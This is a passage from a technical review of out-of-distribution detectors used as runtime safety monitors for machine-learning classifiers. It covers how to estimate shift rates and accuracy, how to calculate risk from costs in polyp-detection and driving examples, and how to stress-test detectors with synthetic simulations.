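*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues, shows that such misses are common. They tested softmax confidence and similar scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that let 95% of ordinary images pass, the detectors missed more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. If an out-of-distribution image shows a class the model was not trained on, the model cannot classify it correctly, so every image the detector misses is also a model error. In that case a_out is zero, so the Fréchet limits coincide and u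 must equal 1 − TPR.

Ordinary images can also make a classifier uncertain. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less confident on ImageNet images containing several kinds of object, even though those images came from the same collection as the training data. False alarms therefore tend to fall on images that are hard to label. If the model also makes more mistakes on those images, the false alarms remove some of its errors, and v is lower than it would be under independence.

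### Measuring the four branches

Developers with labelled calibration data can measure how the detector's misses relate to the model's errors by running both on the same examples and recording both results for each. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues divide the calibration data into four branches, according to whether an input is shifted and whether the detector flagged it, and measure the model's accuracy in each. They note that the model's correctness on a shifted input may be independent of the detector's verdict for some detectors but not for others.

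The cross-validated errors for these accuracies were generally low for ordinary inputs that raised no alarm, and slightly lower for ordinary inputs that did. For shifted inputs, the errors were low on NICO++, Office31 and the camera traps but high on the polyp images and OfficeHome. The single a_out also had high errors on those two datasets. Splitting shifted inputs by the detector's verdict lets a developer measure the dependence between the detector's misses and the model's errors in the calibration data, but an unfamiliar shift may still differ from the shifts in that data.

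The branch that matters most for safety often has the fewest examples. With 1,000 shifted calibration examples, detector A misses 200, and the standard error of the model's accuracy on them is 0.031. At a shift rate of 0.4, this adds about 0.4 percentage points to the standard error of the 15.8% figure, far less than the width of the Fréchet range. With 100 shifted examples, the detector misses only 20, and the contribution rises to 1.2 points.

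A branch can also contain no calibration examples. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues then assume that its probability is zero, which is risky when the detector is good and the calibration set is small. For example, a detector with a TPR of 0.95 has a 36% chance of catching all 20 shifted examples in a calibration set. The developer would then conclude that the detector never misses a shift.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

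A shift detector may be the wrong tool for a fail-safe meant to stop wrong outputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge detectors by how many of the model's errors they catch. They call catching these errors out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. They argue for this partly because nobody can say exactly where shift begins. When they brightened small photographs by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, and it is unclear whether those pictures should count as shifted.

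The first experiment measured the share of a model's errors that a simulated perfect shift detector caught. It used three collections of ordinary images and paired each with nine shifted sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. Even on new classes, where the model gets every shifted input wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93, because the model also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector caught a smaller share in the other two groups, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

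The share of the model's errors that a shift detector catches depends heavily on how common shift is. In the running example, a perfect shift detector would catch 88% of the errors at a shift rate of 0.4 but only 36% at a rate of 0.05, when most errors occur on ordinary inputs. At both rates, 7% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. A less accurate shift detector could do better if its alarms fell on the inputs the model gets wrong. At the lower Fréchet limit, a detector with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 lets no errors through.

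Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors across the 54 scenarios. The detectors ranked differently by errors caught than by shifts caught. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching shifts. Removing misclassified training examples before fitting the detector raised the average share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 0.68.

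*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, proposes three measures that fit the four-outcome table. "Safety gain" is the harm a monitor prevents, "residual hazard" is the harm that remains, and "availability cost" is the useful work the monitor blocks. If every error is equally harmful, these are the shares of inputs in the last three columns. For detector A, they are 0.244, 0.098 and 0.136.

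Later work supports the distinction between catching shifts and catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which shift-detection techniques generally did worse at detecting a model's failures. But a system can combine scores for shifts and errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an output only if the input looks familiar and the model is confident.

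An ImageNet classifier was tested on a mix of ordinary images and shifted images that looked very different from its training data. The error rate among accepted outputs, averaged as the system accepted an increasing number of ordinary images, was 0.098 with softmax confidence alone, 0.099 with a feature-distance score alone and 0.077 with both. On shifted images that looked more like the training data, adding the distance score lowered the rate only from 0.241 to 0.226.

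These figures use the best pair of thresholds at each point on the test data, so two scores could not have done worse than one. In a stricter test, the researchers chose thresholds on one shifted dataset and applied them to another. Two scores reached an F1 of 26.0, and the better single score reached 24.9. Thresholds tuned on the second dataset would have given 31.9, so changing datasets lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it. The measures also count every accepted shifted input as an error, which is right for new classes but overstates errors under changed conditions, where the model is sometimes correct.

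### The case for detecting shift separately

An error detector can be worse than a shift detector for estimating accuracy, which is a different task from blocking wrong outputs. Suppose a developer treats detector B as an error detector and calibrates it on data in which 20% of the inputs are shifted. It flags 68% of the model's errors and 12.5% of its correct outputs. When the share of shifted inputs rises to 40%, it flags 80% of errors and 16% of correct outputs, because it catches errors far more often on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones. An operator who corrected the alarm rate with the old figures would estimate the model's accuracy at 54% instead of 65.8%. The detector's TPR and TNR for shift stay at 80% and 90%, so estimating accuracy from the number of shifts gives the correct figure.

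An error detector with the same error rates on ordinary and shifted inputs would avoid this problem, but softmax confidence and similar scores are unlikely to meet that condition.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting shift and detecting model errors as complementary, although three of its authors had argued in 2022 against relying on shift detection. It proposes three monitors in sequence. The first checks that the system is operating under the conditions it was designed for, the second checks that the input resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs that the model has made a mistake.

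This arrangement was tested on a model that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, and the second checked simple image properties such as brightness and saturation. The tests of the second and third monitors added fog, blur and other corruptions to the pictures but left the position data unchanged, so the first monitor could not detect the corruptions.

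Dario and colleagues argue that a shift detector should examine only the input, not the model's internal features or outputs. Otherwise an alarm could mean either that the input is unusual or that the model has processed a familiar one incorrectly. By that rule, five of the six detectors that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compared are error monitors. Only typicality, which uses a separate generative model, is a shift detector. On four of the five datasets, typicality performed close to chance, so following the rule would have made the shift rate much harder to estimate.

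## From accuracy to risk: adding costs and fail-safes

An accuracy estimate treats every mistake alike, but an operator deciding whether to keep a system running also needs to know what the mistakes cost. Risk, in the sense that engineers use, is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, summed over all the outcomes:

risk = P₁ · C₁ + P₂ · C₂ + …

The event tree already supplies the probabilities. If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the same sum gives accuracy.

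### The costs in the polyp study

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues assign a cost to each outcome for the model that outlines polyps. The costs are illustrative, and most come from US clinical economics. When the detector raises an alarm, a clinician checks the image.

| Outcome | Cost per patient | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | $635 | The endoscopy |
| Necessary intervention | $1,905 | As for an unnecessary one, less $50 because the image is useful for retraining |
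| Unnecessary intervention | $1,955 | The endoscopy, plus the chance that the clinician misses the polyp |
| Failed detection | $6,735 | The endoscopy, plus $6,100 in lifetime costs |

They set the highest tolerable risk at $1,925, roughly the cost of having a clinician check every patient, because a model that costs more than that isn't worth using.

The system stayed below this limit up to a shift rate of about 0.4 without a fail-safe and about 0.9 with one. The estimated risk was close to the true risk with the fail-safe, but far too low at high shift rates without it. The researchers don't explain why, but either an overstated TPR or calibration images that were easier than the deployed ones would have this effect.

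The tolerance in effect requires the model to be about as accurate as the clinician, so the dollar amounts matter less than they appear to. Without a fail-safe, risk is $635 plus $6,100 times the model's error rate, so it reaches $1,925 when the model is wrong on 21% of images. The $1,955 figure implies that the clinician misses about 22% of polyps ($1,320 / $6,100). Doubling the lifetime cost would barely change the accuracy required. The table includes no charge for the clinician's time, which would make interventions more expensive and the model easier to justify. It also treats every patient as having a polyp, because every image in the data shows one.

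### The kind of shift matters more than the exact rate

If we keep the model's accuracy on ordinary images at 0.90 and recalculate the crossing for each of the three unfamiliar collections, we get very different limits. The last column assumes a detector whose TPR and TNR are both 0.75, in line with the best balanced accuracy reported for polyps, and whose misses are unrelated to the model's errors.

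| Shifted images | Model's accuracy | Risk if every image is shifted | Crossing without fail-safe | Crossing with fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoCV2020 | 0.74 | $2,221 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| CVC-Clinic | 0.71 | $2,404 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Etis-Larib | 0.33 | $4,722 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Average of the three | 0.59 | $3,116 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The crossing for the average, 0.36, agrees with the reported figure of about 0.4 but does not describe any of the three collections. A hospital whose new images resembled Etis-Larib would have to stop using the model at a shift rate of 0.20, while one whose images resembled EndoCV2020 could keep using it up to 0.70.

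Suppose a developer calibrates on the two milder collections, but the deployed shift resembles Etis-Larib. At a shift rate of 0.4, the operator would estimate the risk at $1,672, comfortably within the limit, when the true risk was $2,636. Getting the shift rate wrong by 0.1 would move the estimate by only $107. Even if the operator believed every image was shifted, the estimate would rise only to $2,313, still below the true risk.

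The fail-safe crossing of 0.62 is well below the reported 0.9. The detector in the study may have performed better on batches, or the images it missed may have been ones that the model got right. A different balance between TPR and TNR would also explain the gap. A detector with a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.52 has the same balanced accuracy of 0.75, but its crossing is 0.91. However, when nothing is shifted, it costs $338 more per patient than having no fail-safe.

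### How one detector error acts twice

In a system with a fail-safe, the detector's alarms change what happens to each patient and also supply the shift rate that the operator uses to calculate the risk. A mistake about the detector's accuracy therefore enters the calculation twice.

Suppose the detector from the dusk example, with an assumed TPR of 0.8 and a true TPR of 0.5, monitors the polyp model, with average accuracy on shifted images. Of 1,000 images, 400 are shifted, and the detector misses 200 of them. But the operator infers from the alarm rate that only 229 are shifted. Assuming that the detector misses a fifth of these, the operator expects it to miss 46 shifted images, less than a quarter of the real number.

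The true risk is $1,799 and the operator's estimate is $1,511. An operator who knew the shift rate but still assumed a TPR of 0.8 would estimate $1,658. So about half of the $288 error comes from the wrong shift rate, and the rest comes from underestimating how many shifted images the detector misses.

Overstating the TNR has two opposing effects on the estimate. If nothing is shifted and the operator assumes a TNR of 0.95 when it is really 0.90, the extra alarms look like shift and add $59. The operator also expects fewer unnecessary interventions than occur, which subtracts $35. The estimate ends up $24 too high.

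### What a point of TPR or TNR is worth

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest taking the derivative of the tree to see which improvement would save the most. Write A for the average cost of accepting an output and I for the average cost of intervening, with subscripts for ordinary and shifted inputs. If misses and errors are unrelated within each group, then

saving per unit of TPR = p · (A_out − I_out)

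saving per unit of TNR = (1 − p) · (I_in − A_in)

For the polyp model, accepting an output on an ordinary image costs $1,245 on average, and intervening costs $1,950. On a shifted image, accepting costs $3,116 on average, and intervening costs $1,935. If p is the probability of a shift, each extra percentage point of the detector's TPR therefore saves an average of $11.81 × p per patient, and each extra point of TNR saves $7.05 × (1 − p).

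Reducing false alarms and catching more shifts are worth the same at a shift rate of 0.37. Below that rate, reducing false alarms is worth more. The rate is close to the crossing of 0.36 in the earlier table because, at both points, having a clinician check every image costs about the same as having a clinician check none.

A higher TPR can even raise the risk. This happens when a shift is so mild that the model still gets more than about 79% of images right, because each extra correct detection then leads to an intervention with a higher expected loss than accepting the output.

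The same reasoning limits how many false alarms a fail-safe can afford. It lowers risk only if

1 − TNR < p / (1 − p) · TPR · (A_out − I_out) / (I_in − A_in)

With a TPR of 0.75, a detector lowers the polyp system's risk only if its false-alarm rate is below 84% when 40% of images are shifted, 14% when 10% are shifted, and 7% when 5% are shifted. If it raises false alarms on 25% of ordinary images, it lowers risk only when more than 17% of all images are shifted.

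*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for robot arms, with the share of attempts that fail in place of the shift rate. Its monitor stops an attempt that seems to be failing, resets the robot and starts again. In simulation, failed attempts ran until a time limit, so stopping one early saved only the remaining time, while a false alarm threw away an attempt that would have succeeded. Even a detector that recognised every failure at once would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, increased the time spent per completed task compared with never intervening.

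Dario and colleagues' figures allow a similar check for the runway-finding model, which made errors on about 20% of images. The three monitors together caught about half of those errors, but they also blocked good outputs on about 30% of images, or roughly three for every error stopped. If a correct output is assigned zero cost, using the monitors is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about four times as much as an intervention. In the polyp study, that ratio is 4.6.

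A fail-safe can also be expensive to run after a correct alarm. *Conformance as a Distribution*, a 2026 paper on regulating AI by its uses, simulates streams of 2,000 tasks in which a system's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through. A monitor detected the change after 55 tasks on average and switched to a fallback that failed 1% of the time. This reduced failures from 220 to 41 per stream. But the fallback handled about 945 tasks to prevent those 179 failures, so the switch is worthwhile only if using the fallback for one task costs less than about a fifth as much as one failure.

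### Adjusting the threshold to the costs

The best threshold depends on the shift rate because the value of TPR and TNR does. At a shift rate of 0.1, a more sensitive threshold for the polyp detector is worthwhile only if it adds at least 5.4 points of TPR for each point of TNR it loses. At a shift rate of 0.4, it has to add only 0.9 points.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove which rule is best for rejecting inputs when all the distributions are known. The rule adds two quantities for each input. The first is the model's expected loss if the input is ordinary. The second is the product of three terms: the ratio of the input's probability under the shifted distribution to its probability under the ordinary one; p / (1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that are shifted; and the extra loss from accepting a shifted input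 instead of rejecting it. The system should reject the input if the sum exceeds the loss from rejecting an ordinary input. An ideal fail-safe therefore combines a shift detector with an error detector, and rejects inputs more readily as shift becomes more common.

Following this rule makes the shift rate harder to estimate. Each threshold has its own TPR and TNR, so an operator who changes the threshold mid-window has to correct the verdicts from before and after the change separately.

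Franc and colleagues also point out that costs are hard to set when they come in different units. They offer an alternative that needs neither rejection costs nor the shift rate. The developer sets the minimum share of ordinary inputs and the maximum share of shifted inputs to accept, then minimises the model's error on the accepted ordinary inputs.

### Improving the detector or the classifier

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the classifier and the detector in the polyp tree, and concluded that improving the detector reduced risk more than improving the classifier by the same amount. As a test of this conclusion, the table lists the saving per patient from a gain of one percentage point, calculated from the study's costs, a detector with a TPR and TNR of 0.75, and the average accuracy on shifted images.

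| Shift rate | TPR | TNR | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.18 | $6.35 | $1.49 | $41.06 |
| 0.4 | $4.72 | $4.23 | $5.95 | $27.38 |
| 0.8 | $9.45 | $1.41 | $11.90 | $9.13 |

At a shift rate of 0.4, raising both the detector's rates by a point saves $8.95, and raising both the classifier's accuracies by a point saves $33.33. Improving the classifier is the better investment at all three shift rates because a wrong output that gets through costs much more than an intervention.

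The researchers' conclusion does hold if the classifier improves only on shifted images, in which case the detector is the better investment up to a shift rate of about 0.7. They seem to have tested something like this, because their plot covers accuracies from 0 to 1 but risks only from about $1,600 to $2,300. Varying the classifier's accuracy on every image over that range of accuracies would normally change the risk by thousands of dollars.

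Equal gains in the classifier and the detector may not be equally easy to achieve. The classifier is already right on 90% of ordinary images, so at a shift rate of 0.4, making it perfect on those images would save at most $274. Perfecting the detector would save $224 and would also remove the detector's errors from the estimated shift rate, a benefit the researchers mention but do not include in the derivative. They add that the two improvements may be linked, since a better network may also make shifted images easier to detect.

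### Two other ways to calculate risk

*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) calculates risk while designing a system, not while running it. In the simulated car, one network detects vehicles and pedestrians, and a second detects shift, in this case heavy rain. The car brakes if either network raises an alarm. Failing to brake for an obstacle has a severity of 3 because it could cause a head-on collision. Braking for no reason has a severity of 1 because another vehicle might hit the car from behind.

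The shift detector and the obstacle detector share a small processor, and if either misses its deadline, its output for that image has no effect. A larger shift detector may be more accurate but leaves less time for the obstacle detector. Yuhas and Easwaran used a fault tree to combine error rates and missed deadlines into a single risk, then searched for the design that minimised it. At four images a second, the best design with only an obstacle detector had a risk of 0.634. Adding a shift detector and shrinking the obstacle detector's input images lowered the risk to 0.210 without using more of the processor. Yuhas and Easwaran call this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the reduction relative to the original risk is 67%. At five images a second, they found no workable design.

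A correct shift alarm can still cause a failure in this system, because the car brakes for heavy rain even on an empty road. Suppose the severity is 3 for a missed obstacle and 1 for unnecessary braking. When the obstacle detector finds nothing in a shifted image, braking lowers the risk only if more than a quarter of such images contain an obstacle. The calculation therefore needs an estimate of how often obstacles appear, as well as the networks' error rates.

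Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the two networks' errors are independent when neither misses its deadline, and that results are independent from one image to the next. They acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic, because rain persists and braking changes the images that follow. Their risk figures also hold only if the test data contain the same mix of difficult cases as the road. Eight of their ten rain levels counted as shifted, a proportion that would be unusual in a real climate.

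*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) updates the risk while the system runs, as the polyp tree does, but doesn't estimate a shift rate. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which traces how a threat, such as a stopped car ahead, can get past a series of barriers and lead to a collision. The collision rate is the threat's rate multiplied by each barrier's probability of failing. These probabilities depend on current conditions, including the weather, camera faults and the score from a shift detector. In a simulated car, the emergency brake's chance of preventing a collision fell from 0.83 in the lightest rain to 0.06 in the heaviest, which alone multiplies the collision rate by about 5.5.

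The researchers estimated the barrier probabilities from simulated drives, including 300 for one barrier, and assumed that barriers fail independently under given conditions. Over 608 test drives, the changing estimate fitted the number of collisions better than a constant rate, even though they had set the constant to the true average of 0.83 collisions per minute. The estimates were fairly accurate up to about one collision per minute and too high above that. Calculating the risk took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied the inputs lengthened each step from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds.

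| | Polyp event tree | Emergency braking | *ReSonAte* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Track risk in use | Choose a design | Track risk in use |
| Use of the shift detector | Estimates the shift rate and calls a clinician | Applies the brakes | Adjusts the chance that a barrier fails |
| Main data | Labelled images and recent alarms | Simulated images and timing tests | Simulated drives and current conditions |
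| Costs | Dollars per patient | Severities of 3 and 1 | Severity classes, though the tests covered only collision rates |

*ReSonAte* can respond to a single unusual image, without waiting for a window of verdicts to fill. But developers have to learn how each barrier performs under each condition, which is practical in a simulator but much harder in a hospital. The estimates from all three methods can be badly wrong if real conditions differ from the ones the developers sampled.

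### Rare and severe events

An average cost can hide rare, expensive mistakes. A system that makes a $6,100 mistake on one input in ten has the same expected cost per input as one that makes a $6.1 million mistake on one input in 10,000. A developer who tests the second system on 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes, and would then estimate their cost at zero.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a 2026 paper on forecasting rare failures, gives the probability of being caught out in this way. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of the total, the chance that it is absent from m test inputs but appears at least once in N deployed inputs is

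(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one input in 10,000 is such an input, the probability that a test set of 1,000 contains none while 100,000 deployed inputs contain at least one is about 0.90. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that random testing gives very noisy estimates of expected risk when a few failures are extremely costly, and proposes searching for those failures deliberately.

The alarm rate doesn't help with events this rare. With the running example's detector, a shift that affects one input in 10,000 raises the alarm rate from 10% to 10.007%. The detector can still prevent harm by catching individual shifted inputs. If it catches 80% of them and every miss causes a severe failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 inputs is 86%. Catching 99% would reduce that chance to about 10%.

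*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) therefore proposes judging a model by the expected worst case over a given number of inputs instead of by the average. The chance of at least one disastrous input grows with the number of inputs, but the average risk per input stays the same. The paper also finds that errors on ordinary inputs often dominate the overall risk on popular image benchmarks. The polyp model follows this pattern when shift is uncommon. At a shift rate of 0.1, without a fail-safe, about 69% of its errors are on ordinary images.

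A low overall failure rate can also hide a group for which the system works badly. *Conformance as a Distribution* simulates an audit with a maximum failure rate of 5%. The system failed on 15% of cases in a group that made up one-twentieth of the total, and on 2% of the other cases. It passed an audit of 1,600 random cases 99.8% of the time. Checking the group properly required 312 cases from that group, or about 6,240 cases in all if the auditor sampled at random.

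Costs can also vary within a single branch of the tree. Guerin and colleagues note that failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than other errors a self-driving car can make, and that wrongly rejecting a good output can itself be unsafe. Developers can give severe outcomes their own branches, but if they add all the costs into one total, lower costs elsewhere can still offset the severe ones. Hartsell and colleagues instead set a maximum acceptable rate for each class of severity, so a system that causes too many catastrophic failures exceeds the limit no matter how minor its other mistakes are.

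## Testing sensitivity with synthetic detectors

At a given threshold, a real detector has only one TPR and one TNR on each dataset. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report 29 balanced accuracies for real detectors, and only six are above 0.75. The detectors and datasets differ in many other ways, so it's hard to tell whether a good estimate is due to a high TPR, a high TNR or easy images.

A synthetic detector avoids this problem. It is a program that starts with the correct label for each input, shifted or not, and adds random errors at rates the researcher chooses.

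### The procedure

1. Choose a shift rate and draw a stream of inputs, making each one shifted with that probability.
2. Flag each shifted input with a probability equal to the TPR, and each ordinary input with a probability equal to 1 − TNR.
3. Calculate the alarm rate and correct it for the TPR and TNR. To test an accuracy estimate, combine the result with the conditional accuracies.
4. Compare the estimate with the truth, which the simulation has recorded.
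5. Repeat with new random numbers, then move on to the next combination of shift rate, TPR and TNR.

Suppose the detector in the running example receives a simulated stream of 1,000 inputs generated at a shift rate of 0.4, and 407 of them happen to be shifted. The detector flags 331 of the shifted inputs and 61 of the 593 unshifted ones, so the alarm rate is 0.392 and the corrected estimate is 0.417. The error is 0.010 measured against the share of shifted inputs in this stream (0.407) and 0.017 measured against the rate that generated the stream (0.4), so a researcher has to choose one of these as the true value and report which.

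Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, warn about tricks in data generation that have side effects. One such trick here would be to flag exactly 80% of the shifted inputs and exactly 10% of the ordinary ones. The corrected estimate would then always equal the true share of shifted inputs in the stream, so the simulation would hide the noise it was supposed to measure.

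Simulation results are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of repetitions. Morris and colleagues complain that few published simulation studies acknowledge this, and recommend reporting a Monte Carlo standard error, which measures how much a result would change with different random numbers. Dobi and colleagues ran 500 trials per setting in their simulation of content sampling. With 500 repetitions, the average error in the example above would have a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.001. For a detector with a TPR of 0.6 and a TNR of 0.5, it would be 0.007, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 26,000 repetitions.

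### The grid and its results

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues varied TPR and TNR from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 pairs. They kept the 55 pairs with a balanced accuracy above 0.5 and tested them at a range of shift rates. Once balanced accuracy passed about 0.75, the average error in the estimated shift rate was rarely above 0.1.

That threshold depends on the window length. The researchers don't report the length they used, but their result allows a rough estimate. A balanced accuracy of 0.75 means a J of 0.5, so the standard error of the estimated shift rate is at most 1/√n for a window of n verdicts. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error. The mean absolute error, averaged over shift rates from 0 to 1, equals 0.1 when the window holds about 40 to 60 verdicts, depending on how the detector's errors divide between misses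 and false alarms.

If 95% of individual estimates instead had to meet the 0.1 limit, the window would need up to 384 verdicts. But the study measures mean absolute error, so the shorter window is more likely. The next table shows how the threshold changes with window length for detectors with equal TPR and TNR.

| Verdicts in the window | Balanced accuracy at which the average error is 0.1 |
|---|---|
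| 30 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 |

A usable detector therefore doesn't always need a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. With 1,000 independent verdicts and known error rates, a detector only slightly better than chance would do as well. But if each verdict covers a batch of 32 images, even 60 verdicts require 1,920 images.

Good synthetic detectors generally led to close estimates of model accuracy on the five datasets, but some error remained on OfficeHome and the polyp images. The grid includes a perfect detector, and any error that remains with it must come from the conditional accuracies.

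The table compares this remaining error with the noise from a mediocre detector. The figures are for a shift rate of 0.5, single images, and a window of 60 verdicts from a detector with a TPR and TNR of 0.75. As before, the developer calibrates on every shifted context except the one named.

| Context left out of calibration | Error with a perfect detector | Standard error added by the mediocre detector |
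|---|---|---|
| NICO++, water | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Polyps, Etis-Larib | +0.20 | 0.02 |

On NICO++, nearly all the error comes from the detector, so a better one would help a lot. On the polyp images, replacing the mediocre detector with a perfect one would leave the estimate about 0.20 too high. When discussing limitations, the researchers name Office31 instead of OfficeHome as the second dataset with lasting errors. This is probably a mistake, since the model's accuracy was 0.05 on both of Office31's shifted sets.

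### Why balanced accuracy is not enough

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues plot the errors against balanced accuracy. This works fairly well for the corrected shift rate, because its noise depends mainly on J unless the alarm rate t is close to 0 or 1.

It doesn't work for the uncorrected alarm rate, whose bias is

t − p = (1 − TNR) − (1 − J) · p

The false-alarm rate appears in this formula separately from J, so two detectors with the same J can have very different biases. All four detectors in the next table have a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The shift rate is 0.2 and the window holds 1,000 verdicts.

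| TPR | TNR | Alarm rate | Bias of the alarm rate | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.34 | +0.14 | 0.021 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.44 | +0.24 | 0.022 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge has a TPR of 0.76 and a TNR of 0.85, and the second has a TPR of 0.57 and a TNR of 0.92. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, but its counts give an estimated violation rate of 19.6%. The second judge's counts give an estimate of 11.6%, which is much closer to the true rate.

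Collot and colleagues still prefer the first judge, because they want to compare models. The measured difference between two models' violation rates is J times the true difference, because the constant part of the bias cancels out. In 100,000 simulated scenarios with random judges, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by plain accuracy. The same argument applies to an operator who only wants to know whether shift has become more common, provided the detector's error rates haven't changed.

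The example also shows that balanced accuracy can be a poor measure of noise. Corrected estimates from the two judges would have almost the same standard error, about 0.02 with 1,000 responses. The second judge's lower J increases the standard error, but its fewer alarms reduce it by about as much. When shift is rare, a plot of errors should therefore show the TPR and TNR on separate axes.

### Why the results are close to a best case

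The synthetic detector in the study is easier to correct for than a real one. The correction uses the exact TPR and TNR that generated the verdicts. Every shifted input has the same chance of raising an alarm, whether it is slightly blurred or unrecognisable. The detector also doesn't use whether the model's prediction was correct, and each verdict is independent of earlier ones.

Under these conditions, the formulas for bias and variance already predict most of the results, so the simulation mainly confirms that the algebra and the code are right. Morris and colleagues list this as a legitimate use of simulation. They distinguish studies that show a method can work from those that try to "stretch or break" it. For detector errors, the study's grid shows only that the method can work. The accuracy tests are harder because they also include shifted contexts that the calibration data left out.

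A developer can turn the procedure into a stress test by relaxing the assumptions.

| Harder synthetic detector | How to simulate it |
|---|---|
| TPR differs by shift | Give each kind of shift its own TPR, then change the mix after calibration |
| Errors tied to the model's errors | Use one TPR where the model is right and another where it is wrong, with the average fixed |
| Errors clustered in time | Make the detector repeat its last verdict on the same kind of input with a set probability |
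| Reported rates differ from the true ones | Generate verdicts with one TPR and TNR, and correct them with another |

### Different shifts and dependent errors

The earlier snow and dusk scenes are a simple case of the first stress test, because the detector misses dusk scenes far more often than snow scenes. If the true shift rate is 0.4, the average estimate falls steadily as dusk becomes more common, from 0.46 when none of the shifted scenes are dusk scenes to 0.17 when all of them are. The developer doesn't know which mix the model will encounter, so testing the whole range is more informative than testing one mix.

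To make the detector's errors depend on the model's, a simulation must record whether each output is correct. Detectors A, B and C all gave the same estimate of overall accuracy even though the error rates among their accepted outputs differed, so testing overall accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

### A worked example of clustered errors

Consecutive inputs are often similar, especially in video. If a lens reflection causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. The study's synthetic detector cannot reproduce this pattern, because it classifies each input independently.

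To add correlation between verdicts, suppose the detector repeats its verdict on the previous ordinary input with probability r each time it gets an ordinary input, and otherwise flags the input with probability 0.1, as before. It treats shifted inputs the same way, but with a flagging probability of 0.8. Over a long stream, the TPR and TNR are still 0.8 and 0.9, so the correction formula doesn't change.

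The noise does change. Verdicts that are k places apart in the sequence for one kind of input now have a correlation of r^k. Over a long window, this multiplies the variance caused by detector errors by

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

When r is 0.9, the detector makes a fresh decision once every ten inputs on average, and the variance is 19 times as large. The table gives the results for a shift rate of 0.4 and a window of 1,000 verdicts, adjusted slightly for the window's limited length. The true value is the share of shifted inputs in the window. The last column applies when the operator calculates 95% intervals as if the verdicts were independent.

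| Chance of repeating a verdict | Standard error of the shift rate | Equivalent number of independent verdicts | Intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 334 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 112 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 54 | 35% |

With r at 0.9, the standard error of the estimated accuracy rises from 0.011 to 0.046. The operator would need about 18,600 verdicts to restore the original precision, and conditions might well change before they had collected them. The estimate is still correct on average over many windows, so a simulation that reported only bias would not reveal the loss of precision.

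Clustering also undermines the study's result for detectors with a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If r were 0.9, a detector with a TPR and TNR of 0.75 would need a window of about 900 verdicts instead of about 50 to keep the average error in the window's shift rate at 0.1.

Developers can get a realistic value for r by running the detector on ordinary calibration data in its original order and measuring how much more neighbouring verdicts agree than the false-alarm rate alone would produce. They can then do the same with recordings of known shifts. The deployment log is a poor source for r because a long spell of real shift also produces a run of alarms. Shuffling the data first, as developers often do when splitting it into training and test sets, would destroy the information needed to estimate r.

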